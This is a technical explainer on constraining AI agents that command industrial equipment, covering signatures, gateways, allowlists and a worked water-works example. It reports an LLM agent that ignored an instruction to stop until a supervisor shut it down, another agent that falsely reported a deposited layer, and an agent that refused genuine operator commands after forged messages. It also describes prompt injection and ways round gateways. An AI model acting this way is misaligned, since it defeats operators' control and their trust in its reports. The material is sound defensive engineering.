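| Interlocks | The same rules apply to the agent and to the operators' panels | The pump does not run without water flow, whoever asks |

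Penkov and colleagues say that nobody deliberately tried to break these limits. They describe the limits from the documentation and source code, and don't claim that they would resist a determined attack. They cite another laboratory, where a team ran 1,932 attack scripts against the filter protecting its trapped-ion equipment and found that one stage could be evaded. An untested design may have similar weaknesses. Penkov also owns the company that sells the sputtering machine's control software, which the paper discloses. The paper lists 16 defects found during the work, several of them in that software.

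The agent's first two scored mirrors came from the same recipe and had layer pairs about 20% too thick. The calibration figures it had been given from the laboratory's records were wrong for that day's carbon source. After receiving the X-ray measurements, the agent calculated new deposition rates. The next mirror was 2.26% off target and the last was 0.79% off, both within the 3% limit the researchers had set beforehand. Four mirrors are a small sample, and the team had planned to compare them with a mirror made from a human-written recipe but never made one.

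The recipe for the two failed mirrors had passed every check because the limits contain no model of the film. The limits also did not stop a complete run on an empty holder after an operator forgot to load the glass. Before the runs in the chamber, one of the researchers had noticed that the machine's configuration file had the labels for the argon and nitrogen valves swapped. Every recipe written for the machine's emulator until then matched the file but was wrong for the real machine. The safety software could not detect the error because the file was its only source of information about the valves.

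Some hazards came from the interface. A successful reply meant only that the control software had accepted a request, as with the echo after a Modbus write. After a lost connection, the bridge resent only commands that read data, because resending a command that toggled a valve could reverse the first one. When a fault paused a recipe, the machine did not close any valves or stop the gas.

The agent also disobeyed an instruction. It was supposed to stop when the control software rejected three uploads because an operator had left the software in local mode, but it kept checking for remote mode until a second LLM session supervising the work shut the agent down. This caused no harm because the control software blocked the uploads whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

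### Learned controllers and LLM agents compared

A learned controller sets only a few values. The ENEOS controller sets two valves, the one tested with Trane sets 12 values, and the one in the Indiana house sets a single temperature. An engineer can therefore set a minimum and maximum for each one, which covers every request the controller can make. A permitted value can still be wrong for the conditions, as the occupants of the house found.

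Nobody can draw up such a list for an agent that writes programs. Even the number of tools it has is a poor guide to its authority. The sputtering agent had no tool for direct device commands, but it could still switch power supplies and open valves through its recipes. The restriction was useful because it meant these actions had to be written in a text that software could check, and a person could read, before anything moved. However, the check ignored parameter names, so a wrong name caused a failure only once the recipe was running.

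The same difference would appear at the water works. A learned controller there would send one pump rate at a time, while an LLM agent might upload a dosing schedule for the whole day. A check that every rate is below 4 L/h would pass a schedule that keeps the daytime rate overnight, when the water flow is a quarter as high.

In return, an agent can do work that nobody has specified in detail. The sputtering agent revised its own calibration from two measurements and recovered from the same pressure fault five times by retrying. The ENEOS controller could not do either, because it can only move its two valves.

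Handing back control is also easier with the learned controllers described here, because each replaced an existing method that can resume when the AI stops. If the AI stops partway through making a mirror, no such method can take over. Aborting a recipe starts a shutdown that takes about 30 seconds, and an operator dialog left open on the screen can stall the shutdown until someone dismisses the dialog.

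LLM agents also write reports on their own work, and these reports can be wrong. The sputtering agent reported that part of a layer was in place after a run in which the machine had deposited nothing. Penkov and colleagues had guarded against the worst consequence of such errors by having a person enter every measurement used for scoring into records that the agent could not alter.

### How common is it?

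There seems to be no public count of AI systems that control physical equipment. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says data centre operators increasingly use AI to optimise cooling, but warns that published savings are not always comparable and may not reliably predict savings at another site. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. AI control is even less common in homes. Before their own trial, Mulayim and colleagues could find only four peer-reviewed studies that field-tested reinforcement learning in residential buildings, for a total of 43 days.

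LLM agents are at an even earlier stage. According to a 2026 review of 66 studies, cited by Ali and colleagues, language models are still at the research stage for autonomous control of heating and cooling. The review supports using them for interpretation and workflow around conventional controllers.

A July 2026 survey by Takepoint Research covered a narrower subject, the use of AI for OT cybersecurity. Of those who answered, 5.0% had an AI agent in production for a cybersecurity task and another 16.2% were running a pilot or proof of concept. The share that lets agents control equipment could be quite different, because an agent that sorts security alerts may never send a command to a machine. Two security vendors, Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, sponsored the survey with the trade publication Industrial Cyber. Nozomi Networks' announcement (2026) does not give the number of respondents.

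The survey also found that only 11.9% had a formal, reviewed map of the AI decisions that could directly affect equipment, safety systems or the running of the plant. This may be partly because organisations that use AI only to read logs see little to map. But 87.7% were at least planning to use AI for OT cybersecurity, and such a map is best drawn up before the system is connected. Only 7.6% were very confident, based on tests, in their controls against manipulation of their AI tools. At the water works, the map could begin with one line stating that the agent can change the rate of the chlorine pump.

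## What does a signature on a command prove, and can old equipment check one?

The managers of the water works can allow the agent to change the chlorine pump's rate, but the PLC still can't distinguish the agent's commands from anyone else's. A valid cryptographic signature proves that someone with access to a particular key produced exactly this message. It doesn't prove that the command is safe or that anyone at the works wanted it. Most old controllers can't check signatures, so the works will probably need a gateway to do it.

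### Shared keys and key pairs

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver holds the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the two tags. If anyone has changed even one bit of the message, they will not match. The usual method, HMAC, relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short digest:

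HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m))

Here m is the message, H is the hash function, K₁ and K₂ are two values derived from the secret key K, and ‖ means "joined to". The outer hash is needed because a tag made with a single hash of the key and the message is not secure when the hash function is SHA-256, which is very common. An attacker who has seen one such tag can calculate a valid tag for a longer message that starts the same way, without knowing the key.

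A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot produce one. This matters most after an accident, when people may dispute who sent a command. With a shared key, whoever runs the gateway could have made up both the command and its tag. A signature proves that the command came from the agent's side, as long as only that side had the private key. Key pairs are also easier to manage in large numbers. If five senders command forty devices and each sender shares a different key with each device, the plant has 200 secrets to protect. With signatures it has only five, because the devices hold only public keys.

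MACs take less computation than signatures, so they suit small devices. Yang's protocol can add a 16-byte HMAC to each message, which lengthens a typical message from 19 to 35 bytes. Yang measured the device's whole firmware at 27.6 KB of program memory and 0.6 KB of working memory on an ESP32, a cheap microcontroller. Signatures need more memory. *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (Sharif, 2026), a draft specification for signing AI agents' commands, asks for a 32-bit processor and 256 KB of memory. Sharif says a three-dollar chip can sign a message in under 10 milliseconds, but cites no test.

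A MAC therefore suits a small device that receives commands from one gateway over a private line, while a signature suits the agent, because several parties may need to verify its commands. A plant can use both, with the agent signing each command for the gateway to verify and the gateway adding a MAC for the device to check.

### A signed command, field by field

Suppose the water works now has two dosing pumps. Pump 1 is on a side pipe that carries 20 cubic metres an hour, and pump 2 is on the main pipe, which carries 100. An operator wants a dose of 1.4 mg/L in the main pipe, which requires a pump rate of 2.8 L/h. The agent makes a tool call to set pump 2 to 2.8 L/h, and a signing program turns the call into the message below. All values are illustrative.

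| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | agent-east | Tells the gateway which public key to use |
| Asset | east-works/pump-2 | Names one pump at one site |
| Operation | set_rate | Names the action |
| Value | 2.8 L/h | Gives the number together with its unit |
| Nonce | 7f3a91c04be2d658 | A random number that the sender uses only once |
| Time | 09:00:00, 12 October 2026 | Shows when the sender signed |
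| Expiry | 09:00:30, 12 October 2026 | Sets the last moment at which the command is valid |
| Signature | 64 bytes | Covers all the fields above |

The signature has to cover every other field, because an attacker can change any field it leaves out. It also depends on the exact bytes, so "2.8" and "2.80" produce different signatures although they are the same number. The gateway should therefore verify the message exactly as it arrived, before interpreting it.

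The gateway then goes through five checks and refuses the command at the first failure:

1. It looks up the public key registered for agent-east and confirms that nobody has revoked it. A laptop that signs under an unknown name fails here.
2. It verifies the signature. A laptop that borrows the agent's name fails because it lacks the private key, so forgery doesn't work. Alteration fails for a similar reason. If someone changes 2.8 to 28, which would mean a dose of 14 mg/L, the signature no longer matches the message.
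3. It compares the asset with the device it is about to write to. Without this field, an attacker could redirect the genuine message to pump 1, where 2.8 L/h gives 7 mg/L. Changing the field to "pump-1" breaks the signature.
4. It compares the time and expiry with its own clock. An attacker who cannot forge a command may still be able to hold one back until night, when the flow in the main pipe has fallen to 25 and the same pump rate gives 5.6 mg/L.
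5. It checks that it has not already accepted this nonce, and stores it. This defeats replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again before it expires.

The gateway can delete a nonce once its command has expired, so the list stays short. It should store a nonce only after verifying the signature, because otherwise anyone on the network could fill the list with fake nonces.

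The nonce also makes it safe for the software to resend the same signed message when a reply is lost, even if the command is "Raise the rate by 0.2". The gateway recognises the nonce and can repeat its earlier reply without writing to the PLC again. But if the agent gets no reply and makes a new tool call, the signing program adds a new nonce, and the gateway cannot identify the request as a repeat.

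Random nonces do not protect the order of commands. If the agent sends 2.8 and corrects it to 2.4 five seconds later, an attacker can delay the first message by ten seconds so that it arrives after the correction, and it will still pass all five checks. A counter prevents this. The sender numbers its commands, and the gateway refuses any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted from that sender. The gateway must keep the last number through a power cut, or it will accept old numbers again when it restarts.

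### What newer industrial protocols provide

According to CISA, secure versions of industrial protocols have been available for more than two decades (MeriTalk, *CISA Guides OT Operators to Ease Security Costs, Complexity*). Several rely on Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects connections to websites.

| Protocol or standard | Typical use | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| OPC UA | Exchanging data between equipment from different makers | Certificates to identify each side, and a choice of unprotected, signed, or signed and encrypted messages |
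| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Remote sites of electricity and water utilities | A challenge before a critical command, answered with an HMAC |
| IEC 62351 | Power-system protocols, including IEC 61850 | A family of standards that uses TLS for connections and adds authentication to individual messages where TLS does not fit |
| CIP Security | Factory equipment on EtherNet/IP networks | TLS or its equivalent for connectionless traffic, with certificates or shared keys |
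| Modbus Security | Modbus over ordinary networks | TLS with certificates on both sides |

In DNP3's challenge, the device sends a fresh random number and the sender must include it in the HMAC. A recorded answer is useless the next time because the number will be different. The device needs no clock for this, which suits a remote pumping station, but the exchange adds a round trip.

OPC UA leaves more to configuration. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2020) explains that a server offers a list of connection points, each with its own security mode: "None", "Sign" or "SignAndEncrypt". The client picks one, then logs in unless the server allows anonymous access. The server can apply separate permissions to each variable. If a server offers "None" alongside "Sign", a client can choose not to sign. In "Sign" mode, each message carries a MAC made with keys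 that the two sides agreed when they connected. The MAC protects the command in transit but would not prove to an outside investigator who sent it.

Some equipment has very little time for any of these checks. The IEC 61850 standard for substations limits the delay for certain protection messages to 3 milliseconds end to end. These messages can tell a breaker to open when a power line has a fault, and operators fear that signing would take too long on a slow processor. Sharif's specification allows a gateway to add up to 5 milliseconds per message, which exceeds that limit.

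A chlorine setpoint command can take far longer than the 3 milliseconds allowed in a protection circuit. A language model can take seconds to compose a request, and the water in the example takes ten minutes to reach the analyser. An LLM agent is too slow for a protection circuit anyway, so the 3-millisecond limit is a poor reason to leave its commands unsigned.

### How many plants use them, and why others don't

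The best public measurement dates back to 2020, when Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned all of IPv4, the internet's older and smaller address system, every week for seven months. Their last scan, in August, found 1,114 full OPC UA servers, mostly on industrial devices.

| What the server offered | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No message security at all | 270 | 24% |
| Only outdated cryptography | 280 | 25% |
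| At least one recommended setting | 564 | 51% |
| Recommended settings and nothing weaker (included in the row above) | 16 | 1.4% |

When the researchers included other faults, such as missing access control, 92% of the servers were deficiently configured. Of the 564 servers with a recommended setting, 409 presented a certificate that did not meet it, for instance because the key was too short. Several hundred devices on different networks shared one certificate, so anyone who extracted the private key from one device could impersonate all the others.

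These servers were all reachable from the open internet, which a careful owner would avoid. Servers inside plants may have better settings because their owners are more careful, or worse ones because nobody expects a stranger to connect. The scan still shows that buying a secure protocol does not guarantee signed commands. *Assessing the Security of OPC UA Deployments* (2020) attributes part of the problem to OPC UA itself, because it is not secure by default, it is laborious to set up, and several sets of instructions can leave a server insecure.

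In February 2026 CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, based on interviews with equipment owners and operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026) reports that they wanted authentication, particularly message signing, but that upgrading a component to support it could cost as much as the component originally had. Some suppliers also charge licence fees. Many operators preferred to spend the money on dividing up and monitoring their networks, which they found more predictable and easier to justify.

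That is a sensible choice for a plant whose commands all originate inside it. It is less convincing once an AI agent on the business network sends commands to the pumps, because the plant has then deliberately opened a path through the boundary meant to protect it. CISA recommends starting with remote access and firmware uploads. An agent's commands likewise arrive from outside the control network, so they should be an early priority too.

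Signing a message leaves it readable, so operators can still monitor their traffic and trace faults. Part of the resistance comes from many operators having assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which they worried would prevent both. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government bodies, says that authentication and integrity usually matter more in OT than secrecy. It also says that owners often switch off secure features to simplify integration or to keep older equipment working.

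A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or program, and somebody has to issue, renew and cancel it. Most operators in CISA's interviews found this difficult and needed outside help. The work is also often split between operations staff, who look after the field devices, and security staff, who look after the certificates. Operators feared that an expired certificate would cause a device to drop a critical safety message, and some considered ignoring expiry dates at first.

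For alarms and sensor readings, that may be a reasonable compromise. A control room can display an alarm with an expired certificate and mark it as unverified, which is better than not showing it. But if the gateway rejects an agent's command, the pump stays at its previous rate, which an operator has time to correct in most conditions. The works can therefore enforce expiry for the agent from the first day without enforcing it for alarms.

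Many water utilities need other improvements more urgently than signatures. According to an industry coalition, recent attacks hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, and many of the affected devices should never have been connected to the internet and had default passwords or none (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). A utility with such devices should disconnect them from the internet before issuing certificates.

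### A gateway for controllers that cannot verify

The owner of an old controller can replace it or put a gateway in front of it. CISA's zero-trust guide recommends a gateway with TLS where the equipment cannot run a secure protocol itself. The cable between the gateway and the controller still carries plain Modbus, without TLS protection. TLS also authenticates the two ends of a connection, not the individual commands. If the agent's messages pass through another company server that decrypts them, someone who controls that server can change them.

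In the Agent Trust Transport Protocol (ATTP), proposed by Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI, the agent signs every command. The version of 26 August 2026 is an individual Internet-Draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, has not endorsed. Its latency figures are requirements and illustrations, not measurements. The draft is still worth examining because it describes the whole arrangement in detail, including some choices that a plant should not copy.

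#### Wrapping a Modbus write

ATTP puts the Modbus write inside a longer message with a nonce, a timestamp, a signature and a "passport". The passport is a certificate with extra fields, signed by the plant's certificate authority. It contains the agent's name, public key, trust level, permitted zones and expiry date. The gateway sits between the business and control networks.

In the draft's main example, an agent lowers a boiler's burner setting from 850 to 780 °C. The gateway makes twelve checks, which cover the message format, the passport and whether it has been revoked, the trust level, the nonce, the time, the agent's signature, the agent's permission to write setpoints, and whether 780 °C is in the safe range. Sharif allots 1.87 milliseconds to these checks, including 1.6 for verifying two signatures. The gateway then sends the PLC an ordinary twelve-byte Modbus write and signs the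 reply for the agent.

In the example, the agent signs only the part of the message that contains the Modbus write and the reason for it, not the nonce or timestamp. Unless the base ATTP specification protects those in some other way, an attacker who records the message can resend it with a new nonce and the current time, and the old command would pass both replay checks.

The signed part also gives the value as 780 with no unit of measurement, and identifies the boiler only as unit 3. The passport names the plant, but if another gateway in the same plant also has a unit 3, nothing in the signed part shows which one the agent meant. The water works' message avoids both problems because its signed part includes "2.8 L/h" and "east-works/pump-2".

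The reply's status, "verified_and_executed", also overstates what the gateway has confirmed. The gateway bases it on the PLC's copy of the request, which shows only that a register has changed.

#### Trust levels

ATTP has five trust levels, L0 to L4, and the gateway always blocks L0. The minimum level for a Modbus command depends on its function code, the number that specifies the type of operation.

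| Modbus operation | Function codes | Minimum level | What the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read values | 1–4 | L1 | A passport that the agent signed itself |
| Write one value | 5–6 | L2 | A verified device |
| Write several values, or run diagnostics | 15–16, 8 and 17 | L3 | Certification by the organisation |
| Use Modbus to carry another protocol | 43 | L4 | A key tied to hardware |

The function code is a poor guide to how dangerous a command is. Code 6 writes a single register, which might control the brightness of a display or the amount of chlorine in a town's water. An agent that lacks the permission level to write several values at once can also write them one after another.

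The draft is inconsistent about the level required to write one register. Its table requires L2, the boiler example requires L3, and a later passage on water treatment requires L4 for chlorine dosing. The stricter rules make more sense, but a gateway can apply them only if its configuration specifies what each register controls.

"Trust" is also misleading here, because the levels measure how well the plant has verified who holds the key. An LLM agent with its key in a secure chip can reach L4 and still act on a false instruction in a maintenance report.

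#### Revocation

If the works discovers that someone has taken over its agent, it needs to cancel the agent's passport quickly. According to Sharif, ordinary lists of cancelled certificates can take hours to reach every device. In ATTP, the certificate authority sends a signed revocation to all gateways, which must receive it within one second. Each gateway keeps a local copy of the revocation list and drops any of that agent's commands still in progress. Revocation is permanent, so the agent needs a new passport afterwards.

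One second is an ambitious target, but it will probably take much longer for anyone to notice the problem. Revocation also leaves earlier commands in force. If an intruder has set pump 2 to 3.5 L/h, the pump will keep running at that rate after the gateway blocks the agent. The works needs a procedure for checking and restoring every setpoint the agent recently changed.

Sharif provides an emergency override for a passport that has expired or that someone has revoked by mistake. A person must be at the gateway in person and use a hardware token or biometric identification to get a temporary passport, which lasts at most an hour. CISA's guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable". At the water works, the operators should also be able to set the pump at its own panel without a passport.

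#### Introducing the gateway in stages

The draft introduces signature enforcement in four stages, because a plant that blocked all unsigned messages on the first day might also block an old program everyone had forgotten. In the first stage, the gateway only records unsigned traffic. In the second, it checks signatures and logs violations but still lets unsigned commands through. In the third, it starts blocking them. The fourth stage raises the required trust levels and adds hardware-bound keys. Each stage should last at least 30 days.

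An unsigned command can therefore get through for at least the first 60 days. That may be unavoidable for machines that have exchanged messages for twenty years, but a new agent has no old connections to preserve. The works could require signatures from its agent immediately while it inventories everything else.

Sharif also claims that ATTP would have prevented the reported attack at Oldsmar, because the gateway would have refused unsigned commands from the operators' screen. But a plant using ATTP would have to give the operators' workstation a key, so the change to the lye setting would have carried a valid signature.

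### Looking after the keys

A signature is only as trustworthy as the protection of its private key. The key should never appear in the input to the language model at the water works, because a prompt injection could then cause the model to output it. The separate signing program should hold the key and sign only tool calls in the agreed format.

Sharif's draft requires the certificate authority's key to be in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key but does not release it, and recommends similar protection for gateways. For agents, it recommends hardware storage at L3 and requires it at L4. Hardware storage prevents a thief from copying the key and using it elsewhere, but it does not stop an intruder on the agent's computer from using the hardware to sign a command. ICS-CERT found the same problem with the signing certificates on Triconex engineers' workstations.

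Replacing keys regularly limits how long an undetected thief can use a stolen one. The draft calls for new keys at least once a year at L1 and L2, every three months at L3 and every month at L4. Each change could also lock out the agent by mistake, and monthly changes create that risk twelve times a year. The gateway can reduce the risk by briefly accepting both the old and the new key.

CISA's guide advises against directly connecting the identity systems of the business and control networks. The plant should therefore register the agent's key with an authority it controls, even though the agent runs on the business network. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the company's log-in system could create a fake agent that the gateway would accept.

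Industrial equipment can stay in use for decades, perhaps longer than its cryptography stays secure. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the signature method in Sharif's draft, which leaves quantum-resistant methods to later versions. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) notes that cryptographic mechanisms are built into the devices and applications that send and store data. Replacing a method may therefore mean updating every device that uses it. Buyers of new controllers should ask whether the signature method can be changed without replacing the hardware.

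### Plants that are cut off

Some plants have no outside connection, and others lose it in a storm or during an attack. CISA advises designing each part of the network so that it can keep its critical functions running on its own. A gateway that had to check every passport with a distant server would not meet this recommendation.

The gateway can verify a signature without a connection because it already holds the public keys, but it needs a connection to receive new revocations. Sharif's draft requires gateways in a section of the power grid that has separated from the rest to keep using their last saved list of revoked agents. If the owner revokes an agent after the connection fails, the isolated gateway will accept its commands until the agent's passport expires. In the boiler example, the passport is valid for three months. A one-day passport would stop a revoked agent sooner, but it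 would also lock out a legitimate agent on the second day of an outage.

The water works can avoid the choice. If the connection to the business network fails, the agent on that network can't reach the pump anyway, and the operators take over at the local panel. The problem arises only for an agent that runs inside the isolated part of the plant, and the operators could renew that agent's passport locally each day during the outage.

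ATTP also depends on accurate clocks, because the gateway accepts only messages sent within 30 seconds of its own time. An isolated gateway whose clock drifts by one second a day will start refusing valid commands after a month. An attacker who can alter the clock might also make an expired command valid again. Sharif requires authenticated time signals, which an isolated plant would have to generate itself. Longer windows, such as the 60 seconds that the draft allows for satellite links to oil wells, tolerate more drift but also let the gateway accept commands that have been delayed longer. A challenge like the one DNP3 uses doesn't depend on a clock.

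### What signatures do not solve

*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how far these methods can help with LLM agents. The researchers studied a home in which three agents, running on different models, controlled lights, switches and other devices. The agents communicated over MQTT, a protocol in which a central program, the broker, distributes messages to subscribers. All 100 ordinary commands the researchers examined included a sender, a time and an identifying number, so the records looked complete.

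But the agents had filled in those fields themselves, and nothing verified them. The researchers sent four test messages: one with no sender, one with a false sender, one replayed, and one sent directly to a safety-critical channel. The broker accepted all four. The home's encrypted network didn't prevent this, because it protected traffic between the machines but didn't show which agent had written a message.

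A separate key for each agent, with nonces and permissions for each channel, should stop all four. Zhan and colleagues regard these as mature techniques that would transfer directly from older industrial systems. But they did not build or test them, and their evidence comes from a single home.

The older techniques assume that the programs at each end behave predictably, but LLM agents do not. After the forged messages, the main agent began treating everything on the channel as suspect and refused genuine commands from its operator. A person had to confirm them through Telegram, a separate messaging service. Signatures would probably have helped here if ordinary software had discarded the forgeries before the agent read them. They would not have helped against a false instruction in a document the agent was supposed to read.

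The water works' agent could still get its request for 3.5 L/h from a supplier's manual. The signing program would sign that request like any other, and the command would pass all five checks. Investigators could start with the agent because the signature would correctly prove that it sent the command, but the chlorine would already be in the water by then.

Adding the agent's reasons to the signed message doesn't solve this. In Sharif's boiler example, the signed part includes a pressure reading, the reason "pressure_above_threshold" and a model confidence of 0.94. The agent supplies all three, and a misled agent could supply equally plausible values. The gateway would have to read the pressure from the instrument to check the reason. An approval receipt from a named person would show that somebody had agreed to the command, which the agent's signature can't show.

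The gateway is the other weak point. The PLC accepts any Modbus write that the gateway sends, so an intruder who controls the gateway doesn't need the agent's key. The intruder can skip the checks, set the pump to 26 L/h and send the agent a correctly signed reply that reports 2.8 L/h. Adding a MAC between the gateway and the device, as Yang's protocol allows, would not prevent this because the gateway holds the MAC key too.

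For safety-related commands, Sharif requires two gateways to verify each message. This helps if an intruder has taken over only one, but two copies of the same software can have the same flaw, and the same administrator may have access to both. A controller that verified the agent's own signature would remove the need to trust either gateway, but few old controllers can do that. With plain Modbus behind the gateway, the works has to rely on protections that the gateway cannot change, such as a pump that physically cannot exceed 4 L/h and a second chlorine analyser wired to cut the pump's power.

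## How is a list of permitted actions written and enforced?

The action allowlist limits what the agent at the invented water works may ask for, even when a request has a valid signature. The gateway refuses every request that isn't on the list, including commands that nobody thought of when writing it, which a list of forbidden commands would let through.

### From the device to the daily total

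A good entry narrows the permission in several layers. This one covers pump 2, on the main pipe, and its figures are illustrative.

| Layer | What the agent may do | A request that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Command east-works/pump-2 | Any command to pump 1 |
| Operation | Set the rate | Recalibrating the pump |
| Type and unit | Send one number in litres per hour | 43 mL/min, although that is about 2.6 L/h |
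| Range | Request 1.6 to 4.0 L/h | 26 L/h |
| Rate of change | Move the rate by at most 0.4 L/h in 30 minutes | A jump from 2.4 to 3.0 L/h |
| Cumulative budget | Move the rate by at most 0.8 L/h a day without a person | A third step of 0.4 L/h |
| Conditions | Act only while the pump is in automatic mode | Any change while a technician has the pump in maintenance mode |

The gateway can check the first four layers from the message alone. For the other three it also needs the pump's current rate, its recent changes and its operating mode. It should read the rate and mode from the equipment and keep its own record of the changes.

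At the normal flow of 100 cubic metres an hour, the range corresponds to doses of 0.8 to 2.0 mg/L. The minimum catches the earlier unit mistake that slowed the pump to 0.156 L/h.

### The rules as inequalities

Let *r* be the requested rate and *u* the current rate, both in litres per hour. The size of the change is |*r* − *u*|, which is positive whether the rate goes up or down. Let *H* be the sum of all changes in the last 30 minutes, and *D* the sum of the changes in the last 24 hours that no person made or approved. The gateway allows the request only if all three of these hold:

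- 1.6 ≤ *r* ≤ 4.0
- *H* + |*r* − *u*| ≤ 0.4
- *D* + |*r* − *u*| ≤ 0.8

Suppose the agent makes four requests in one morning, starting from 2.4 L/h with nothing yet counted. All four are within the permitted range.

| Time | Request | 30-minute total | Daily total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:55 | 2.4 to 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Refused, because 0.6 is above 0.4 |
| 09:00 | 2.4 to 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Allowed |
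| 10:00 | 2.8 to 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Allowed |
| 11:00 | 3.2 to 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Refused, because 1.2 is above 0.8 |

The refused request at 08:55 does not count towards either total, since the pump did not change. The last step is no larger than the two before it and is refused only because it would take the daily total over its limit.

These rules also limit two errors described earlier. An agent that raises the rate by 0.2 L/h every minute while it waits for the analyser is now refused after two increases, so the rate stays at 2.8 L/h instead of reaching 4.4. An injected request for 3.5 L/h is refused because it would raise the rate by 1.1 L/h in one step. A patient attacker could still reach 3.2 L/h on the first day and 4.0 on the second, so the budget mainly gives staff time to notice.

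The 24-hour period should be a rolling window. If the total reset at midnight, the agent could take steps of 0.4 L/h at 23:00, 23:30, 00:00 and 00:30 and raise the pump from 2.4 to 4.0 L/h in an hour and a half.

All agents that control the pump should also share one budget, because two agents with separate budgets could together change the flow rate by twice the allowed amount. The gateway has to process requests one at a time. Otherwise, it could check two simultaneous requests against the same remaining 0.4 L/h and approve both. If a restart erases the record of changes, the gateway should fail closed by treating the budget as used up until a person resets it.

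Rounding errors can also make a gateway enforce a limit inconsistently. Computers usually store decimals as binary approximations, and in the common 64-bit format 3.2 − 2.8 comes out slightly above 0.4. A gateway that compared these numbers directly would allow the step at 09:00 and refuse an identical step at 10:00. The gateway can avoid this by counting in whole hundredths, as the PLC's register does, because 320 − 280 is exactly 40.

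It also matters whether a rule defines the values it allows or the values it refuses. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes ScopeGate, a program that checks AI agents' tool calls, including payments, before they run. An early version let through a payment whose amount was NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". Every size comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that refuses amounts above the ceiling doesn't refuse it. The corrected version allows an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the ceiling. The pump's rules have the same form, so they also reject NaN.

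### Five places to enforce the list

The works could put these rules in any of five places, and each can enforce a different part of them.

| Place | What it can check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Nothing reliably | A model that misreads or disregards them |
| The tool interface | Operation, type, unit and range | A command sent by another tool or program |
| The gateway | All seven layers | A command that takes another route to the PLC |
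| An industrial firewall | Which computer may write to which register, and on some models which values | A bad command from a gateway that an intruder controls |
| The controller | Range, step size and operating mode, for every sender | A change to the controller's own program |

Instructions to the model are the easiest controls to write and the weakest. The agent that made X-ray mirrors disobeyed an instruction to stop, and this was harmless only because the control software refused to comply. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that two attempts to limit a research assistant's tool calls through its prompt failed, so the developers put a cap of 30 calls per answer in the code.

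Many owners may be relying on instructions without realising it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that developers give their agents. Between 84% and 96% of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the software that runs the agent. Telling the model the limits is still worthwhile because it will then waste fewer requests, but owners should assume that it may ignore them.

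Code enforces a check in the tool interface, but that code usually runs on the same computer as the agent. If the agent can also run programs there, it may be able to send a message without using the tool. Mellafe Zuvic says ScopeGate can run inside the application, as a separate program beside it or at a central gateway, and protects equally well in all three places as long as every consequential call passes through it. The tests covered only ScopeGate running inside the application. For a pump, the central gateway is safer because the agent's computer cannot alter it.

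An industrial firewall is a useful second barrier. It can let only the gateway write to the PLC, and only to register 11. But it can't determine why the gateway sent a value, or whether it is in litres per hour.

Limits in the controller's program apply to everyone, including an intruder who has taken over the gateway. The controller should reject an out-of-range value instead of replacing it with the nearest permitted one. If it silently changed 26 L/h to 4.0 L/h, an obviously wrong command would still raise the dose from 1.2 to 2.0 mg/L.

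#### Why the agent must have no other route

This enforcement works only if the gateway is the agent's only route to the pump. The PLC doesn't check where a command came from, and a device using Yang's protocol normally doesn't either. An agent with a second connection could therefore bypass the gateway and exceed every limit.

Some of these connections are easy to overlook. The agent might have a saved password for remote access to an operator's workstation, or permission to edit a file that the control software loads every night. It might also pass the job to a second agent with wider rights. Shah and Kathrotia recommend checking that an agent delegating a task grants only rights it has. They leave open the problem of an attacker steering an agent onto an unlogged side channel.

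To check that the agent can't bypass the gateway, someone at the plant can log in with the agent's account, on the agent's computer, and try to reach the PLC, the operator screens and the engineering workstation without going through it. Every attempt should fail. The test needs to be repeated whenever the agent gets a new tool.

### What agent software checks by default

Developers who build an agent on common software get little of this automatically. Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 paper, which Shah and Kathrotia mention, audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. None of the three frameworks checked the values in each call by default.

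LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let a developer choose which tools an agent can use. Once the model picks a tool, LangChain and LlamaIndex look it up by name and run it with the model's arguments. They may check the form of those arguments, such as whether an amount is a number, but they don't check whether the caller is allowed to use that amount. Stripe's toolkit also restricts the types of action and what the payment key can do, then passes on the model's choice of amount and customer. If the works built its agent this way and added no other checks, a request for 26 L/h would go through because 26 is a valid number.

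In a demonstration using a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed request to redirect a merchant's payments to an attacker's account. LangChain carried it out, while ScopeGate refused it because the account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate also refused 48 hand-written attempts to bypass it. In a further test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and kept trying, but all 29 of its unauthorised requests failed.

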